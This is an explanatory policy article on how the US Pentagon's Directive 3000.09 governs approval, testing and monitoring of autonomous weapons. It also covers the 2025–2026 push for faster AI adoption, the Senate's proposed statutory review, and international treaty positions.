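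Some failures will appear only in service. The manual therefore requires a plan for monitoring fielded systems, and calls for testers to support automatic alerts and the ability to return to an earlier version. Monitoring can be slow to show a problem. Suppose a weapon's rate of wrong attacks rises from one in 100 to three in 100. Its owners should expect about three wrong attacks in the next 100, but an unchanged weapon would also make three or more about 8 per cent of the time. They might need some 300 attacks to be reasonably sure the rate had risen, and about nine of those would have been wrong. Software that raises an alarm when behaviour departs from normal can react sooner, but if it keeps updating its measure of normal, it may miss a gradual decline.

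Richard and colleagues conclude that the decision to field such a system has to continue after it enters service. They propose that test evidence expire under conditions set in advance, and that someone be responsible for the uncertainty that remains. For example, an army's approval of the munition could lapse after a software update, after the first battle in a new kind of terrain, or when the enemy changes its camouflage.

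## The rules for approving autonomous weapons, and how they are applied

Testing protects people only if someone reads the results and has the authority to reject the weapon. In the United States, Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, gives that authority to a few senior officials. Most new autonomous weapons need their approval before full development begins and again before troops receive them, in addition to the checks required for any new American weapon.

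### Which weapons need senior approval

The munition from the testing example circles over an area, recognises rocket launchers and dives on them. No operator selects the launcher, so the munition is autonomous. It needs senior approval unless it fits one of the Department of Defense's four exemptions:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to select their own targets
- supervised weapons that attack only equipment, not people, to defend a base or a crewed ship or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks
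- supervised weapons that attack only equipment, to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

None of these exemptions covers a munition that searches for launchers behind enemy lines. The army could still avoid the review by buying the munition for use only with an operator who picks each launcher from a video feed. This exemption depends on how the army intends to use the weapon, so it would apply even if the software could choose launchers without an operator. A commander who later wanted to use the munition that way would need the approval that the army had skipped.

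Early research needs no senior approval. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon policy director, told reporters in 2023 that the directive does not cover science and technology work. According to Breaking Defense, that work includes field experiments. The army could therefore fly experimental munitions over its own range for years, but it would need approval before sending even a few prototypes to a war, because any operational use counts as fielding under the directive.

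### What the officials must verify

Three people must approve the munition before formal development: the under secretaries of defense for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking American military officer. The munition needs a second approval before fielding, from the same officials except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the one for research and engineering. A working group that includes lawyers, testers and Joint Staff officers advises them.

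| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows "appropriate levels" of it | Trials have demonstrated this with the actual controls, training and tactics |
| Time and area | The design keeps attacks within the intended limits | No separate check |
| Bystanders | The design and planned use account for risks to anything that is not a target | No separate check |
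| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed performance and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Faults and tampering | The design minimises them | Protections are in place, and someone monitors for changes that could cause failures |
| Operators | No separate check | Training is adequate and the controls are easy to understand |
| Law | Lawyers have done a preliminary review | Lawyers have done a further review |

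If the munition cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input". Once it is out of radio range, it cannot get operator input, so it must terminate the engagement. The officials check that the design follows this rule, but their review before fielding has no separate item for it. The directive's general policy does require enough testing to give confidence that the munition will follow the rule.

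The directive sets no maximum error rate. Test plans must meet a standard "consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement", so a munition intended for use in an empty desert may need less evidence than one intended for use in a town. That is sensible, but it means two sets of officials could accept quite different error rates for the same weapon.

The directive also does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment", which Human Rights Watch criticised in a review of the 2023 text. It does not require a human operator in the loop, and it sets out how to approve weapons that select targets without an operator. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official incorrectly says that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

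The approval applies only to a munition whose design and use are close to what the officials reviewed. The army needs a new review if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change enough to fall outside the original approval. Using the munition against radars instead of launchers would probably require one. Retraining its classifier to recognise a new camouflage net might not, though the army would still have to test the change.

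### Exemptions and waivers

The 2023 edition added the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles, which could be very broad. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, gave Breaking Defense the example of a robot dog carrying supplies, with an automatic cannon to protect itself. If it wandered near an enemy tank formation, it could fight without senior approval, as long as it did not target people. Tanks usually have people inside, and almost any shot fired in enemy territory could count as self-defence.

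The 2023 edition also widened the exemption for air defence, so the weapon no longer has to be at the base it protects. Breaking Defense concludes that if the network fails and nobody is on site, the weapon may still fire. The text is less clear, because operators must be able to stop an exempt weapon before it does unacceptable damage, and a battery that keeps firing after losing its link arguably does not qualify. But if the battery holds fire when it loses the link, an enemy can jam the link and then hit the base.

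In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials involved in the approvals can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The army could then field the munition without the three signatures. It would still have to test the munition and have lawyers review it, because the waiver does not cover the parts of the directive that require those steps. The secretary of defense must now report waivers outside the Pentagon, under the provision in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*.

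### Does the directive take missed attacks as seriously?

The directive focuses more on unintended engagements than on failures to engage. Its stated purpose is to reduce failures that could lead to unintended engagements, and the standard of testing depends on how much harm such an engagement could do. After a weapon is fielded, officials must watch for changes that require more testing, so that they can be confident it will "continue to avoid unintended engagements" and resist interference. The directive does not similarly require them to check that the weapon still attacks its intended targets.

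Suppose the munition once attacked a bus, and engineers respond with an update that makes it more cautious. It no longer attacks buses, but it also fails to attack half the launchers. The directive requires retesting after a change, to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". The update would pass that test easily because it reduces the risk of attacking the wrong target, even though it leaves troops under rocket fire in more danger.

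The directive partly covers missed attacks. Before a munition is fielded, testers must assess its effectiveness as well as its safety, and one that never attacked would fail. The directive's greater focus on unintended engagements is also reasonable, because the ordinary rules for buying weapons already require tests of whether a weapon works, and an army has a strong incentive to notice one that doesn't. Civilians near the launcher have no part in that process, so a separate review on their behalf makes sense.

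But the munition's decision threshold affects both failures. If one group of officials looks mainly at wrong attacks and another at hits, each may ask for a change that makes the other's problem worse. Someone has to decide how many missed launchers to accept in order to spare one bus, and the directive does not require anyone to specify that number.

The directive is less strict about air defence, where a crew that misses an attack may be killed within a minute. Both editions exempt systems such as Patriot and Aegis from senior review, according to Breaking Defense. The exemption makes it easier to field defences that fire in time, but it removes a layer of review from weapons with a known record of unintended engagements.

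Human Rights Watch argues that the 2023 edition also narrowed the definition of an unintended engagement. The old definition covered force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators did not mean to target, while the new one covers force "against" them. On this reading, if the munition hit a launcher and the blast destroyed a house, the definition might no longer cover the house. A Pentagon official told the group that the change was meant to broaden the definition. The new text still includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage, which weakens the objection. It leaves out only damage that the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

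### What is known about actual reviews

In 2019, more than six years after the policy's first edition, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Either no weapon had met the conditions for review or officials had waived it for those that did. The most demanding part of the policy may therefore not have stopped or changed any weapon in its first six years.

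The record since then is secret. Human Rights Watch reports that in January 2023 an official told campaigners at a briefing that he could not comment on individual weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that in October 2023 officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons they had reviewed or would review. Secrecy about a particular weapon is reasonable, because an enemy could learn what to prepare for. A yearly count of approvals, refusals and waivers would reveal much less, and would show whether officials ever refuse approval.

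Without such a count, the directive shows what the Pentagon requires but not how it applies those requirements. Nor does the text show whether the three officials read the test data closely or sign whatever their staff give them. People who know the process disagree about its effect. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the 2023 edition was meant "to give a green light" to managers, who could now see which requirements they had to meet. Paul Scharre thought the old process was so vague that programme managers would not have known whom to approach. If they are right, the clearer rules make approval easier to obtain but also make a review more likely to take place.

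### Fewer testers and faster adoption

Since 2025 the Pentagon has cut back its testers while trying to adopt AI faster. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous staff. This office approves operational test plans for the largest weapons programmes and judges, under Directive 3000.09, whether the autonomous ones have met the standard. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would also cut the office's funding by two-thirds (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*), though Congress decides the actual budget.

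The department's AI Acceleration Strategy followed in January 2026. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes its two most important changes. The strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive non-statutory rules on testing, contracting and hiring. It also required the department to adopt the most advanced AI models within 30 days of their release, and left the method to later guidance.

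Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not a statute, so the board may be able to waive its testing rules. There is no public evidence that it has waived any. The 30-day rule applies to AI models, not weapons, and the directive excludes systems that are not weapons, such as software that suggests targets to a human planner. However, if engineers put a newly adopted model inside a munition, the munition would need the usual tests and approvals.

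The presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 called for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Kane and Chaudhry say it also set a one-month deadline for deploying new models, but its text contains no such deadline.

Kane and Chaudhry also criticise the memorandum for not naming an office to ensure that AI systems are reliable and for not funding that work. This is only partly right, because the White House told the director of national intelligence and the defence secretary to submit standard methods for testing AI within 120 days, with the defence secretary acting through the director of the National Security Agency. It also asked for plans for an AI test range, but made them depend on money from Congress.

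The memorandum's 90-day deadline for updating the directive passed on 3 September 2026. In late July, Tan described the update as still pending, and no new edition is known to have been announced in the three months after the deadline. The 2023 text therefore still appears to be in force, though the Pentagon could have finished a revision without publishing it. According to CSIS, the yearly review is the directive's first fixed revision cycle, though department rules already required officials to update or cancel every directive within ten years.

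In September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. Such a command needs authorisation from Congress. If Congress passes no law, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo. The command's approved mission is to build cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers. It is unclear whether it would have any part in the reviews under Directive 3000.09.

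### The case for speed

Hegseth's reason for the new command is that the Pentagon buys weapons too slowly to keep up with the technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force made the same argument, refusing to accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). By November, Hegseth had issued a corrected version of guidance meant to speed up approval of weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Many of these weapons would not need senior review under Directive 3000.09 anyway, because they defend bases or ships under human supervision and attack only equipment.

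The argument for fast approval is strongest where the enemy adapts quickly, because slow approval then causes failures to engage. Suppose an enemy repaints its launchers every eight weeks, and the munition misses every launcher in a pattern it has not learned. If engineers can train, test and field an update in two weeks, the munition works for six weeks out of every eight. If they take ten weeks, the enemy has repainted again before each update arrives, and the munition never works.

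Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology may be outdated six months after officials write it. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 edition, was not especially worried about a new one, because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. Commanders have good reason to reject a weapon that might hit their own troops, but less reason if its errors would harm people far away instead.

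### The critics' case

Kane and Chaudhry agree that the Pentagon had to remove many of its old barriers, but object that it did not build the staff, test facilities and legal capacity to replace them. In May 2026 the department raised the number of AI suppliers on its most secret networks from one to eight without a matching increase in any of these. It also missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects and made no statement about their progress, so the faster rules had not yet produced the results meant to justify them.

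They also argue that rushing an evaluation defeats its purpose, because operators learn to distrust a system when nobody has established how it fails, and then bypass it. Operators could also trust it too much, since the West Point cadets gave more weight to an adviser described as well tested. Either way, a 30-day limit restricts what testers can learn. To complete 299 trials in that time, they would have to run about ten a day, which is easy with a simulator but hardly possible with live missiles.

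Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week after the presidential memorandum, warning that a rapid update of the directive could endanger American troops and allies. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the risk if the new edition sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. According to a summary from his Senate office, he also asked how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire, and whether an enemy might cause an incident with an autonomous weapon to turn a host country against American bases. An ally that lost a school or an airliner to an American munition might well close its airspace, so a single mistaken attack could restrict a whole campaign.

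Kane and Chaudhry report that in the 2026 war with Iran, the US military used Claude, through a targeting system called Maven, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Early in the war, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school labelled as a military site, reportedly because of outdated data, according to NOTUS. AI may not have caused the error, since human planners can also work from old data. But at a rate of about one target every 86 seconds, ten officers working without a break would have had less than 15 minutes to check each one.

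Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. Directive 3000.09 would not solve this problem even if officials applied it perfectly. If software proposes a target and a person approves it, the weapon that carries out the strike is semi-autonomous or ordinary and needs no senior review.

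### The Senate's proposals

A defence secretary can rewrite a directive that a predecessor signed, so some senators want to put the review into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included such a provision in its draft of the annual defence bill. The provision is based largely on the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, proposed by Coons and Reed (2026).

The Coons–Reed bill keeps most of the directive's two checklists and applies them to AI capabilities as well as weapons. It differs from the directive in several ways that matter to the munition:

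| Question | Directive 3000.09 | Coons–Reed bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who verifies the weapon? | Three officials at each stage | The under secretary for research and engineering, who consults the vice chairman before fielding |
| How long does approval last? | Until the weapon or its use changes substantially | Three years |
| What happens to weapons exempted earlier? | They stay exempt if their use does not change | They need a review unless the bill exempts them too |
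| What does Congress learn? | The directive itself requires no report | The Pentagon reports every year until 2037 |

A three-year limit would force officials to re-examine a munition that has changed gradually. Monthly software updates would produce 36 versions in that time, each perhaps too similar to the last to trigger a review. The bill is looser than the directive in other respects. It would let one official decide, whereas the directive requires three to agree, so an appointee who favoured speed could approve a weapon despite a colleague's doubts.

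The bill's exceptions are also broad. The directive exempts supervised air defences only if they protect bases with people, crewed platforms, or uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The bill would exempt any supervised weapon that attacks equipment to intercept a sudden or massed attack. Exempt weapons would also fall outside the bill's testing duties, whereas the directive's testing rules apply to exempt weapons too. This would make little difference while the directive stayed in force, but if a later secretary cancelled it, Patriot's successors could lose a testing requirement that now applies to them.

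Another exception covers weapons that no human monitors continuously, which could include the munition once it flies out of radio range. The defence secretary would first have to review the weapon and find it safer and more reliable than approved alternatives that humans constantly supervise. The secretary would then notify the defence committees in Congress, any of which could block the exception by objecting within 30 days. Comparing the weapon with what troops would otherwise use is a sensible test in principle, but the secretary would make the comparison, and the bill does not specify how many missed targets or wrong attacks would count as less safe.

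The committee's version, as Liang describes it, adds requirements that would help investigators after a failure. Weapons would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would also set up a repository for reports of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Depending on how officials define a system failure, these could include a munition that flew past a launcher, or missiles that would not launch, as on the Danish frigate. The repository would cover much of what is missed when inquiries start only after someone dies, but officials could not calculate failure rates from it without also counting successes.

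The bill would also make the operational test office responsible for ensuring that every covered weapon and AI system works as anticipated, including those it does not currently oversee. The office has half its former staff and could hardly do this without more money.

The House committee's version is much shorter. It requires the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive, but leaves more decisions to the department. In the summer of 2026 both texts were still committee drafts, and Liang thought it uncertain whether Congress would pass the Senate's rules. The 30 November memo on the new command included plans for talks with Congress until the end of December, and for the possibility that no law would follow. The memo concerns the command, not the review, but a similar command was also in the Senate committee's bill, which suggests that Congress had not yet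 agreed on the bill.

### Rules outside the United States

Most countries have no published equivalent of Directive 3000.09, but many have a legal duty to review new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain, China and Russia are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but Directive 3000.09 also requires a legal review.

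A lawyer reviewing the munition would have to determine whether it can distinguish launchers from buses, and would need the testers' help to do so. Article 36 therefore makes predictability a legal matter indirectly, since nobody can judge whether a weapon is lawful without knowing what it tends to attack. But it sets no testing standard and does not require states to publish their reviews. It is also aimed at unlawful use, so a munition that failed to attack any launcher could pass review.

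In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people, and limiting what the rest can target and where and for how long they can be used. The ban on unpredictable weapons would apply to how a force uses a weapon as well as to its design, so the same weapon might be allowed in one place and banned in another.

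Commanders and the Red Cross both want officers to know what a munition will do, commanders so that they can plan around it and the Red Cross to protect civilians. The word "sufficiently" is hard to apply, because a treaty would need some way to decide whether a munition that chooses targets well in clear air but badly in smoke is predictable enough, and in which weather.

The American directive doesn't ban any category of weapon, and Human Rights Watch points out that officials can approve any autonomous weapon, including one that targets people. By 2023, more than 70 countries wanted a treaty with both bans and restrictions, while the United States preferred voluntary commitments. Its 2021 proposal for a code of conduct won little support. The November 2026 decision to have experts draft an instrument within two years moves the talks forward but leaves open whether the instrument will be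 binding.

China has proposed a ban that would cover very few weapons. In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks, it described unacceptable weapons as lethal, free of human involvement throughout their operation, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond what people expect. A munition with fixed software, or one that an operator can recall, would not fit that description. Russia has argued that existing law is enough. In December 2023 it voted against a General Assembly resolution on the dangers of autonomous weapons, and China abstained.

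China and Russia are both investing heavily in autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch. The White House accuses America's competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but its memorandum offers no evidence. Diplomatic papers cannot settle the matter because they do not show who must approve a Chinese or Russian munition, what tests it must pass, or how often anyone has refused approval.
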